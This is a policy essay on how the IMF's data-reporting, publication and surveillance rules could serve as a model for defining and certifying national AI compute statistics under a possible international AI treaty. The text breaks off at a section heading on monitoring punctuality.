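# IMF data standards and surveillance as a model for certifying AI compute statistics

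## How the IMF vouches for figures and what an AI treaty would need

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), an organisation of about 190 states, monitors its members' economies and lends to members that run short of foreign currency. Both tasks depend on statistics that governments supply about themselves, and the IMF has rules for obtaining those statistics, getting them published and judging how well countries produce them. An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could run into the same difficulty if it based each state's duties on how much AI computing power the state holds. Some governments would then have a reason to underreport, and somebody would have to decide which reports to trust.

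Proposals for checking compliance with an AI treaty rarely draw on the IMF's statistical work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, instead draws its lessons from nuclear inspection, chemical weapons inspection and financial regulation. The IMF wrote its rules for statistics such as inflation and currency reserves, so applying them to AI is an inference.

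### Computing power and its units

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A training run is the process that sets an AI model's internal parameters, usually by working through large amounts of data. Its size is the total number of FLOP it takes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these quantities, puts the training run of the language model Grok 4 at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

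Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Other analysts use 16-bit operations, so two governments could honestly report different totals for identical chips.

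The size of a training run, measured in FLOP, is the speed of the chips multiplied by the time they run. Sixteen H100s at their 16-bit peak perform about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations per second, and would need roughly a week to complete 10²² FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the same hardware would take two years. A treaty can therefore restrict large training runs by monitoring large clusters of chips.

### What a treaty would count

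A tier is a class of states that have the same obligations, and a trigger is a figure that changes a state's obligations when it crosses a set threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states holding fewer than a million H100-equivalents only had to publish a yearly total, while states holding more had to admit inspectors. A state whose total rose from 900,000 to 1.1 million would then have to admit inspectors because of that one statistic.

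No such treaty exists. The first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not rank states by compute. Two 2025 proposals suggest what negotiators might count, though neither sorts states into tiers.

The more detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and subjects runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to approval and monitoring by an international body. To make these limits enforceable, states would have to bring every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000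 worth of chips in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would submit a register of these clusters, with the location, type and number of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers, and would then update it at least every 90 days.

Those thresholds apply to clusters and training runs, and the draft contains no national total. A treaty with tiers could obtain one by adding up the compute in each state's register, though the total would omit clusters too small to declare. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They would prefer to limit what trained systems can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training, so they limit compute instead.

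*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, and would have to pause if AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, found the risk unacceptable. The paper leaves the threshold unspecified. The institutes would set it, revise it and choose how to calculate it. The international proposals reviewed in the paper would start regulation at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, and researchers disagree on whether to count only a model's initial training or also its later refinement and use.

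Cloud companies would also report how much compute their customers use, whereas Scher's register counts the chips on a state's territory. A country full of data centres rented to foreigners would rank high in the register but low in the cloud reports. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) note in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that their own data has this limit, since a machine's location does not show who uses it.

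In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes something closer to a treaty that ranks states, in which only countries with AI regulation certified by an international agency could import the most advanced chips. But a tiered treaty would need someone to certify a quantity rather than a country's regulation.

### The IMF's mechanisms

Article VIII, Section 5 of the IMF's founding treaty requires every member to supply the economic data the IMF needs. *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026), a manual for IMF staff, sets out how this works in practice. Under what the IMF calls the capacity defence, a member does not breach this duty if it is unable to produce a figure, or a more accurate one.

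Publication is separate and voluntary. After Mexico's 1994 devaluation and the crises that followed in Asia and elsewhere, the IMF concluded that investors had lacked the information to tell sound economies from weak ones, and it pressed members to publish more. Countries that subscribe to its Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) follow requirements for coverage, periodicity (how often a figure appears) and timeliness (how soon it appears after the period it describes) (Financial Stability Board, 2013).

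The IMF uses the Data Quality Assessment Framework (DQAF) to judge how a country produces its statistics. Assessors look at certain prerequisites and then at five dimensions: assurances of integrity, methodological soundness, accuracy and reliability, serviceability, and accessibility. They judge accuracy by whether the statistical office follows good practices, such as assessing its source data.

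The IMF calls its regular monitoring of members "surveillance". The main form is the Article IV consultation, usually held yearly, in which IMF staff review a member's economy, discuss policy with its government and report to the Executive Board. The Board is a standing body whose directors cast weighted votes on behalf of the members. Staff also grade how well the member's data serve surveillance, from A (adequate) to D (serious shortcomings).

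If required data are missing or inaccurate and the capacity defence does not apply, staff raise the matter with the government. The Managing Director, who heads the IMF, can then send a formal letter and report a breach to the Board. The Board may call for remedies and can eventually issue a declaration of censure, a public finding that the member has failed to correct the breach.

### Separate judgements, and no certificate of truth

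These mechanisms answer different questions, and a favourable answer to one does not carry over to the next.

| Question | Where the IMF answers it | What a favourable answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the member supply the required data? | Article VIII, Section 5 | Whether the best figure it could produce was right |
| Did it publish on time? | SDDS | Whether the punctual figure was right |
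| Does it produce statistics soundly? | DQAF | Whether the firms and agencies behind a given figure told the truth |
| Are the data good enough for IMF analysis? | Data adequacy grade, A to D | Whether they are good enough for any other use |

The IMF deliberately assesses whether a member has met its legal duty to provide data separately from whether the data are adequate for analysis. A member may supply everything the law requires and still leave staff without enough material for in-depth analysis. A poor country with a weak statistical office can also earn a D for adequacy without breaching its obligations, because the capacity defence excuses members that are unable to provide the data.

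The grade IMF staff give a country's data depends on what they need the data for. One of the manual's examples is the base year for gross domestic product, the reference year for measuring growth, which it is good practice to update every five to ten years. If a country has let more than ten years pass but the structure of its economy has changed little, staff may still judge the coverage of its national accounts "broadly adequate". They may decide that the data hamper their work if the same lapse occurs in a fast-changing economy.

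Members must report accurately, and a member that knowingly supplies wrong data is in breach. But a member only has to give the most accurate number it can from the information it has, and in a civil war that number may be far from the true figure. Under the manual, the member normally produces the figure itself. IMF staff may help with estimates only where the member lacks capacity, and they must label any estimates of their own. Compliance therefore means that a government reported as well as it could.

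For compute, a state could do well on all four questions and still leave a data centre off its chip register. It could submit the register on day 120, convert everything into H100-equivalents by the agreed formula, employ excellent statisticians and satisfy every analyst who asked for detail, and the omission would go unnoticed until someone found the data centre.

### What certification would take

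Certifying a figure means formally stating that it may be relied on for a specified use, based on a specified standard of evidence. The use determines how precise the figure has to be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a state held that fleet, the estimate would be precise enough to place it above a threshold of 500,000, but not to show whether it was above or below a threshold of 2 million.

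Nobody certifies national compute figures in this sense, and for a long time hardly any existed. In 2023, *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. The OECD's *AI compute* bases its measure on what cloud providers make publicly accessible. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Epoch AI's worldwide total, more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, is based on company accounts and analysts' estimates.

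An IMF mechanism is worth borrowing to certify AI compute statistics to the extent that it establishes that the figures are accurate, is fast enough, works when few firms hold the data, and binds powerful states.

Checking a state's figures for accuracy requires evidence that the state does not control. Nuclear inspectors compare a state's declarations with on-site checks, environmental samples and satellite images. The IMF relies mostly on members' own numbers, and Argentina, which it censured in 2013, kept publishing inflation figures for years after outside economists had stopped believing them. Compute is easier to observe than inflation, at least in the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues expect data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents to be detectable from their size and power draw, though smaller sites would be harder to find.

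The IMF is slow by the standards of AI hardware. Its manual allows about twelve months between the first suspicion of bad data and the Managing Director's letter. In complex cases, up to 18 months can pass between the first suspicion and the member's deadline to reply. The Board then has 90 days to take up the case. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. At that rate, the leading machines would become two and a half times as powerful in twelve months, four times as powerful in 18, and about a quarter more powerful in the 90 days between two of Scher's registers.

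Economic statistics pool returns from thousands of businesses, so one false return barely changes the total, and publishing the total doesn't reveal any one business's figures. Belfield estimates that governing advanced AI means dealing with five to ten companies. So few companies would be manageable to inspect, but a single company could push its host country over a threshold, and the national figure might reveal to rivals how much hardware the company owns. The IMF doesn't require members to report data so detailed that they disclose the affairs of individual corporations. This exception is minor for most economic statistics, but a compute treaty that copied it could exclude much of the information it needed.

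Formally, the IMF's reporting duty applies equally to all members, and a government cannot use its own national security laws as an excuse not to report. But a Board with weighted votes enforces the duty, and a country that never expects to borrow has less to fear from the IMF's disapproval. An AI treaty would have a more severe version of this problem. The United States and China lead in AI, and in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues they are the only initial members of the governing council, each with a veto over the technical body that would check the registers. Scher and colleagues accept this so that both countries will join, and rely on the two to watch each other. Any training run above 10²² FLOP, in any member state, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

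## Deciding what must be reported and how it is counted

The treaty has to define a state's compute figure before anyone can check it. Negotiators would have to list what each state must report, choose a unit, and decide which state counts a chip that is hosted in one country but owned by a company from another. For economic statistics, the IMF has a short list of required data in its founding treaty, a longer list that the Executive Board can extend, and working agreements with each government on how to compile the data.

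### The two lists

Article VIII, Section 5 allows the IMF to require any information it "deems necessary for its activities", so the Board can demand new data without amending the treaty. The section also names twelve kinds of national data as a minimum, including official holdings of gold and foreign currency, trade by country of origin and destination, the balance of payments (a country's transactions with the rest of the world), national income and price indices.

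The twelve items show why that power is useful. Members still have a legal duty to report their gold production and their gold trade with each country, although the IMF considers these data outdated and by long-standing practice takes no action against members that omit them. A compute treaty that wrote "H100-equivalents" into its main text could have the same problem once the H100 is obsolete.

In 2004 the Board adopted a second list, Annex A, with twelve more items such as the money supply, gross domestic product, consumer prices and external debt. In April 2024 it added another fifteen, including the total debt of all levels of government, central banks' purchases and sales of foreign currency, and measures of banks' financial health. The IMF's *Review of Data Provision to the Fund* (2024), the staff paper behind the change, explained that the 2004 list no longer matched what staff needed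 to analyse.

Members had one to three years to prepare. Reporting began with the third quarter of 2025 for most of the bank measures and with the second half of 2026 for currency purchases. The breakdown of government debt by currency, maturity and type of creditor starts with 2027, because some countries need time, money or new legislation to produce it.

Five of the 27 items apply only to members whose financial sectors are systemically important, meaning large and connected enough for trouble to spread abroad. A member that joins this group later has three years to start reporting most of the extra data. This is the closest the IMF's reporting rules come to setting tiers of members with different reporting requirements. A compute treaty could likewise ask small holders for a yearly total and large holders for a breakdown by site and owner, though three years would be a very long grace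 period for AI hardware.

The process is slow. The Board first discussed the new list in March 2019, eight years before the last items take effect. In that time, the performance of the leading machines would increase more than a thousandfold at the nine-month doubling time in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The Board's decision, published as the IMF's *Review of Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2024), says that the next review should normally wait at least five years. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would let the head of its technical body change the compute thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it.

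Some of the delay came from bargaining. IMF staff wanted members to report the debts of state-owned companies, but some directors doubted that countries could collect the data and disagreed about which companies posed a risk. Staff also proposed including debt guaranteed by any level of government, and many directors objected to the cost. Both items became voluntary. For the new debt breakdowns, members have to cover only 80% of the debt, because tracing the rest could be too expensive for some.

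### Understandings and manuals

For "gross external debt" to be a definite number, someone has to decide which debts to include and when to send the figure. The IMF does this through what it calls general understandings, which are default rules, based on international practice, for methodology, scope, periodicity and timeliness. The table compares the rules for external debt with the choices that a compute treaty would face.

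| Element | Gross external debt at the IMF | A possible rule for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | International guides to external debt and the balance of payments | One formula for converting chips into H100-equivalents |
| Scope | Debts of government, the central bank, banks and other sectors to non-residents | All AI chips in clusters above a set size, including chips in storage |
| Periodicity | Yearly | Every 90 days, as in the draft treaty's register |
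| Timeliness | Within four months | Within a set number of days |

IMF staff and a government can replace the defaults with specific understandings that suit the country. These may allow a different definition, a longer delay or less frequent reports, as long as the data still serve the IMF's work and match the commonly understood meaning of the indicator. Staff must justify any weaker arrangement by the country's capacity or circumstances. Some of these understandings are unwritten practices, and the IMF has given its country teams until the end of 2026 to document them.

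The general understandings are based on detailed international manuals, such as the System of National Accounts and the *Balance of Payments and International Investment Position Manual*. The IMF encourages but doesn't require members to follow them. A country may use an older edition or a sound national method if the result is adequate for surveillance. New editions of both manuals are on the way, and the IMF expects them to become its recommended method only in 2029 or 2030, once enough countries have switched.

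An economist can read the metadata and adjust for these differences. They are a bigger problem for a trigger, because two states with identical chips could be placed in different tiers if they had agreed different definitions with the treaty body. States would also bargain over each specific understanding. A compute treaty could still allow specific understandings on delivery dates and data sources, but it would need the same unit and attribution rule for every state.

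The IMF's recent work on currency intervention is the best precedent for starting without a manual. Central banks buy and sell foreign currency to influence exchange rates, but there is no internationally accepted definition of which transactions count as intervention. IMF staff had no data for about 50 economies, which held a third of the world's foreign currency reserves. They defined intervention by the purpose of a transaction, then listed the kinds of transactions they would presume to count or not count. Buying dollars to steady the exchange rate counts, while buying dollars to pay the central bank's own suppliers does not. Staff can then compare the reported figure with changes in the country's reserves.

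Negotiators could define AI compute in the same way. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft covers any chips that could be configured for AI, provided the cluster is powerful enough. Presumptions would settle most cases in advance. For example, a rack of H100s in a data centre would count, but a warehouse of games consoles would not.

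### The missing manual for compute

Compute has no equivalent of the System of National Accounts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts this with company finance, where shared accounting principles let investors compare firms. Without a standard for compute, a company's use of it is hard to audit.

The OECD and Epoch AI publish figures for AI compute, but governments do not submit either set. The IMF does not let a member meet its reporting duty through a commercial data provider such as Bloomberg unless the government also publishes the series. If a compute treaty adopted that rule, a state could not meet its duty just by citing Epoch AI's figures.

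Treaty proposals also use different quantities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify AI agreements, compares eight proposals and finds numerical thresholds in only four. Those four would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of them would also regulate hardware, starting at processing speeds that range from 16 H100s (about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations per second) to 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 60 times as fast.

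A manual would also need a way to show where each number came from. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark built from records of past training runs, does this on a small scale. It labels each compute figure as reported by the original source, derived under documented assumptions, replaced by a stand-in measured in another unit, or unavailable. The labels proved necessary because one dataset had a column called "cost_flops" that actually contained the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. A treaty body could attach similar labels to national returns, so that readers could see whether a total was compiled from serial numbers or estimated from electricity bills.

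### Converting and retiring chips

The draft treaty defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It also expresses the unit as a "Total Processing Performance" score, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input. The H100's score is 989 × 16, or 15,824. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit operation, but the H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so its score is about the same at either precision.

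Other chips may not have that balance. A chip designed mainly for 8-bit operations might perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second but 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations. It would equal about one H100 at 16 bits and about two at 8 bits, so a country with 300,000 of these chips could report roughly 300,000 or 600,000 H100-equivalents. The processing score is also ambiguous, because the chip would score 16,000 at 16 bits and 32,000 at 8 bits, and the draft's definition does not specify which to use. The simplest fix would be to use the higher result. Scher and colleagues already do this for training runs, where they count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

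Any single unit also leaves something out, because training depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on speed. Scher and colleagues consider these less important, but they still bring a cluster under the treaty if it has more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), even if its chips are slow. Without that rule, a developer could spread a banned training run across slow chips with a lot of memory.

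Electrical power is another possible unit. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures AI data centres in gigawatts. Power is easier to observe from outside than a chip count, but newer chips do more computation per watt, so a country that replaced its old chips could double its compute without using more electricity.

A standard also needs a rule for when a chip stops counting. Economists face the same problem with machinery, and often estimate a country's capital stock by adding up past investment and subtracting equipment that has probably worn out. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed lifetime. A country that installs 100,000 H100-equivalents a year for six years has 600,000 if none have been retired, 500,000 if chips last five years and 400,000 if they last four. If the threshold for a higher tier were 550,000, the country would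 reach it only under the first assumption.

A register that tracks chips by serial number would avoid the assumption, but it would still need a definition of retirement. A chip that a company has unplugged and stored can go back into service within days. That chip may be worth almost nothing to an economist valuing the capital stock, but a treaty meant to limit large training runs should probably count it until someone confirms that it has been destroyed or that another state has added it to its own register.

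### Location, ownership and use

Even a perfect chip count does not determine a national total, because chips can be counted by where they are, who owns them or who uses them. Suppose a hypothetical country's data centres contain 600,000 H100-equivalents. Foreigners own 250,000 of them, and the country's firms own another 150,000 abroad. Foreign customers use 300,000 of the chips in the country, while residents use 180,000 in other countries.

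| Basis | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Everything in the country | 600,000 |
| Ownership | 600,000 − 250,000 + 150,000 | 500,000 |
| Use | 600,000 − 300,000 + 180,000 | 480,000 |

All three figures are correct, but the country would exceed a threshold of 550,000 by location and stay below it on the other two counts.

National accountants solved a similar problem by publishing more than one total. Gross domestic product covers production within the country, while national income adds what residents earn abroad and subtracts what foreigners earn in the country. For wealth, the international investment position records what foreigners own in the country and what residents own abroad. It is the only item in Article VIII with its own escape clause, which requires members to report it only "so far as it is possible". Governments often struggle to track what their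 residents own abroad, and they would have the same trouble counting compute by owner.

Most existing figures count AI computing capacity by where it is located. *AI climate trajectories* places 93% of AI data centre capacity in ten national markets, using figures that include construction planned up to 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. In the same dataset, China's share had reached about 40% at the start of 2022, but the paper could not determine whether this reflected a real surge or gaps in the data.

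*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, criticises earlier work for equating a data centre's location with control over it. The review records the operator's nationality, where available, separately from the host country, because a country may have many data centres while American companies run the most expensive ones.

Counting chips by location is practical because the host government has legal authority over the building and can count the chips inside it. But it is easy to game. The invented country could move 51,000 H100-equivalents across the border and report only the remaining 549,000, even though the same firms would still own the moved chips and the same customers would still use them. A count by ownership would still include those chips, but a company could transfer them to a subsidiary in a third country, and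 the treaty would have to specify whether they count toward the subsidiary's country or the parent's.

Use is the hardest of the three to measure. Cloud customers change from hour to hour, so a state would have to report an average over some period. Some customers also buy through resellers, so a chip's owner may not know who is using it. Yet use is also the closest to what many proposals are meant to control, which is who can train a powerful model.

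The IMF's 80% rule would be dangerous in a compute treaty. If the treaty required owners' nationalities for only 80% of the chips in a country, the invented state could leave them out for 120,000 of its 600,000 chips. If foreigners owned all of those 120,000, an outsider would know only that the ownership count was between 500,000 and 620,000, and couldn't tell whether it was above or below the threshold.

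A treaty could require states to report all three totals and base each obligation on the most relevant one. A duty to admit inspectors suits the state where the chips are. A duty to license large training runs could fall on the state whose companies run them, wherever they rent their hardware. Using the highest of the three totals for every purpose would close some loopholes, but it would count many chips twice, once for the host and once for the owner, and push both states towards stricter tiers.

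### What counts as one training run

Treaties that limit training need a second kind of statistic, the number of operations used to train a model. There are two common ways to estimate it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, accepts both in its guidance, an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

One method estimates training compute from the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. A language model learns from short pieces of text called tokens, and each token requires about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters afterwards. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which uses this formula to estimate the emissions of AI training, reports that the multiplier usually falls between 5 and 8. For a hypothetical model with 100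 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, a multiplier of 6 gives 9×10²⁴ FLOP and a multiplier of 8 gives 1.2×10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, so the choice of multiplier would determine whether the presumption applied to this model.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware used. The EU version multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed, and utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieved). *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, applies the formula stage by stage. In one stage, eight chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25×10¹⁵ operations per second, ran for 900 seconds at 30% utilisation, which comes to about 4.9×10¹⁸ FLOP.

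Utilisation is a large source of uncertainty. For its larger model, the developer used the utilisation it had measured while training the smaller one and arrived at 4.6×10²³ FLOP. Assuming a flat 30% would have given about 2.1×10²³, and assuming peak speed would have given 7.1×10²³. All three figures are far below the EU threshold, but a run twice as large would exceed the draft treaty's legal limit of 10²⁴ only if it were counted at peak speed.

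The Frontier Model Forum's rules contain a tension over how to count repeated operations. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. The Forum excludes these repeated operations because they do not make the model more capable, but a count based on hardware tends to include them because the chips are busy while they do the work. Repeating the whole prediction step would raise the multiplier from about 6 to about 8, an increase of about a third, whereas the Forum allows approximations to change the total by less than 5%.

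A deeper disagreement is over where a run begins and ends. Developers usually try several versions of a model and abandon most of them. The Forum excludes the abandoned versions because the final model does not directly contain what they learned. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would include them, to give companies fewer ways to game a threshold. If a company spends 8×10²⁴ FLOP on its final model and 3×10²⁴ on discarded versions, it stays below 10²⁵ under the Forum's rule but exceeds it under the paper's. The paper has the better case for a treaty, because abandoned versions teach developers which choices work, and a company could move much of its real effort into them if it knew they were not counted.

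Casper and colleagues would also count the compute behind a "teacher", a larger model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one. Otherwise a final training run that used little compute could produce a model whose abilities depended on compute somebody else had used. They would exempt openly available resources and work done only for safety, so that the rules don't discourage either.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, and that a recital in the Act includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and synthetic data generation in that total. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

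Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. They set a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model, and apply it to every model created before the treaty. Their definitions include no rule for adding successive runs together, so ten further runs of 9×10²² FLOP each would total 9×10²³ FLOP, nine times the limit, without any single run exceeding it.

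Compute totals can be too high because records often list the same work several times. *SLDBench v2* counts each training run once, at the highest cost recorded for it, however many intermediate versions it produced. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a future technical solution in which a secure processor attached to each chip issues a receipt for that chip's share of the work. Anyone with the receipts could trace a finished model back to its starting point and add up the operations.

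A training run may also take place in more than one country. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large one. If two countries host the sites and each reports only the operations performed on its own territory, both could honestly report a run below the limit even if the total exceeded it. The treaty would need to require one state to report the whole run and note how much of it took place elsewhere.

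### What a state may withhold

Article VIII both creates and limits the duty to report. A member can argue that it lacks the capacity to supply the data, and the IMF gives it the benefit of any doubt. Neither the treaty nor the Board has set criteria for judging capacity. A country that has just suffered a devastating natural disaster clearly lacks it, and a country that admits to having the data but refuses to share them clearly has it. In cases between these, IMF staff consider how complex the data are and how developed the country is. This defence is not permanent, because the member must still supply provisional figures as best it can and improve its statistics over time.

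When a compute treaty took effect, nearly every member could claim that it was unable to supply the data, because national compute statistics barely exist and many governments have no law requiring companies to report their chips. The treaty would therefore have to require members to pass such a law by a fixed date. After that, a wealthy state with a few dozen large data centres would struggle to argue that it could not count them.

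When the IMF gives a country the benefit of the doubt over a weak excuse, its economists work with poorer data, but a compute treaty that did the same might let a state keep the lighter obligations of a lower tier. Negotiators could instead treat a state without a credible figure as above the threshold until it produced one. That would be harsh on poor countries, though most of them could show fairly easily that they have no data centre of the relevant size.

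Members cannot use national security law or confidentiality clauses in contracts to justify withholding data from the IMF. Those that face such obstacles get a transition period to change their laws or renegotiate their contracts.

The IMF is strict about secrecy, but it made concessions when it asked governments for data on currency intervention. Those that withheld the figures mostly cited confidentiality, and some feared that disclosure would make intervention less effective. The Board gave them no right to refuse but reduced what they had to report. Staff had first proposed to include other public bodies acting for the central bank, but the final version covers only the central bank. The central bank reports its purchases minus its sales for each half-year, without the prices, and has six months after the period ends to send the figure.

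States would probably strike the same kind of bargain over military compute. A state might agree to include the chips of its armed forces and intelligence agencies in one national total if it didn't have to say where they were. This would be better than a security exemption, under which a government could shrink its declared total by transferring data centres to the defence ministry. But the total would be much harder to check without the locations.

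### When three firms hold the chips

The last limit is the exemption for data that would disclose the affairs of individuals or corporations. The IMF respects it even in the new data on government debt, where it asks members to report lending by other governments for each country but does not ask them to name commercial creditors.

Even a national total can reveal roughly how much compute a company holds. Suppose that three firms hold all 600,000 H100-equivalents in a country, with 340,000, 230,000 and 30,000, and the government publishes only the total. The second firm can subtract its own 230,000 to learn that the other two hold 370,000 between them. As an estimate of the largest firm's holding, that is too high by 30,000, or about 9%. Epoch AI's public estimate for Google DeepMind is far less precise than this.

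Statistical offices use the p-percent rule to catch such cases. They withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's value to within p percent. Written as a formula, with T for the total and x₁ and x₂ for the two largest contributions, they withhold it when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

The left side is the smaller firms' combined holdings, here 30,000, which equals the second firm's error. With p set at 10, the right side is 34,000, so the office would withhold the total. With p at 5, the right side is 17,000, and the office could publish the total. In a country with only two firms, the left side is zero, and the total fails the test at any value of p. In a country with only one firm, the national total is that firm's inventory.

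Statistical offices apply the rule to publication. The exemption in Article VIII goes further, because it lets a member withhold information from the IMF itself, even when the IMF would keep it confidential. A state with three large owners could argue that its national total disclosed the affairs of a corporation and decline to report it. It could refuse breakdowns by owner or site even more easily. The case for refusing would be strongest in states where one or two companies own nearly everything, and a single new data centre could push such a state over a threshold.

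The IMF already works around the exemption when it lends, because it can make data on specific firms a condition of the loan. A government that refuses does not breach Article VIII, but it may not get the money. A compute treaty could attach a similar condition to something that states want, such as access to advanced chips.

Omitting the exemption would be simpler. The draft treaty's register has no such exemption, and anyone who knows who owns the registered sites can work out each company's holdings. The treaty body could collect these figures in confidence and publish only a range. If it announced that the country held between 500,000 and 750,000 H100-equivalents, the second firm could conclude only that its two rivals together held between 270,000 and 520,000. For a single threshold, the body could publish only whether the state was above or below it.

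Companies would then have to trust the treaty body with their figures. The IMF has long experience of protecting confidential data. Its archives are immune from subpoena, members can restrict sensitive data to a few named staff, and the most sensitive material can be kept on paper in a secure office. But its Executive Board, whose directors represent governments, has a right to see any data that Article VIII requires. Directors rarely ask for it, but government representatives on an AI treaty body might ask constantly, since governments treat their leading AI companies as strategic assets. Scher and colleagues go further and would have their technical body pass information about declared training runs to both the United States and China, so that each can check the other.

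## Publishing figures on a fixed schedule

A treaty body that receives compute figures in confidence has to check them by itself. If states also published some of the figures, chip makers, electricity companies and rival governments could check them against their own information. The IMF has run a voluntary system for publishing economic data since 1996, alongside its members' legal duty to report to it.

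### Three levels of commitment

In October 1995, after Mexico's crisis, a committee of the IMF's Board of Governors recommended a standard for publishing economic data, and the Executive Board approved the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) the following March. According to the IMF's *Tenth Review of the International Monetary Fund’s Data Standards Initiatives* (2022), the standard was meant to keep economic imbalances from building up unseen. The Executive Board later added a less demanding level, now known as the enhanced General Data Dissemination System (e-GDDS), and a stricter one, SDDS Plus.

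| Level | Started | Intended for | Data categories | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-GDDS | 1997, reformed 2015 | Countries at an early stage of statistical development | 15 encouraged | 111 in January 2022, of which 68 published data |
| SDDS | 1996 | Countries seeking access to international capital markets | 19 required | 50 in January 2022 |
| SDDS Plus | 2012 | Countries with systemically important financial sectors | 28 required | 27 in January 2022, 32 in March 2026 |

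Before 2015, participants in the lowest level had to describe how they produced their statistics but did not have to publish any. The top level, SDDS Plus, adds data such as the assets and debts of each sector of the economy. The IMF's *Mauritius Adheres to the International Monetary Fund's Special Data Dissemination Standard Plus* (2026) reports that Mauritius was the 32nd country to adhere and the first in Africa. Countries can join SDDS Plus before they are ready to publish everything. The United Kingdom joined in August 2022 and has since added the last three categories of data, as the IMF announced in April 2026.

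The IMF calls these levels tiers, and each country chooses its own, so no country has to understate its figures to get into a lower one.

### What subscribers publish, and when

The SDDS covers production and prices, government finances, banking, and dealings with other countries. The current rules are in an annex to the IMF's *Summing Up by the Acting Chairman* (1996), which the Board has amended several times. Subscribers must publish gross domestic product every quarter, within three months of the quarter's end, and consumer prices every month, within a month of the month's end. They must publish official reserves (the foreign currency and gold that a central bank can use to defend its currency) within a week of each month's end.

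Gross domestic product is comprehensive but slow to appear, so subscribers also publish a monthly production index that roughly tracks it. They supplement the balance of payments with monthly figures on trade and reserves.

Subscribers must announce release dates in advance and release each figure to everyone at the same time. A government that holds back a bad inflation figure until after an election will therefore miss a date it has already announced. Subscribers also disclose which officials see the data early, and they identify any ministers' comments that accompany a release.

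Each country has a national summary data page, a website that shows the latest and previous values of every required series. The country's metadata, which describe its statistics, appear on the IMF's Dissemination Standards Bulletin Board and must state where its methods differ from international ones. Once a year, the country certifies that the metadata are accurate or corrects them. This is the only certification in the system, and it does not cover the figures.

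The rules allow some flexibility. A country without a stock market does not need a share price index. Gross domestic product and the balance of payments can come out later if the faster series that track them are on time. A country can also publish up to two other categories less often or later than required, usually by no more than one reporting period. It cannot use this option for reserves or external debt, where a delay could hide an approaching crisis. Since 2022, IMF staff have also been able to suspend enforcement after a war, natural disaster or similar emergency, for up to three years in total.

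### Monitoring punctuality

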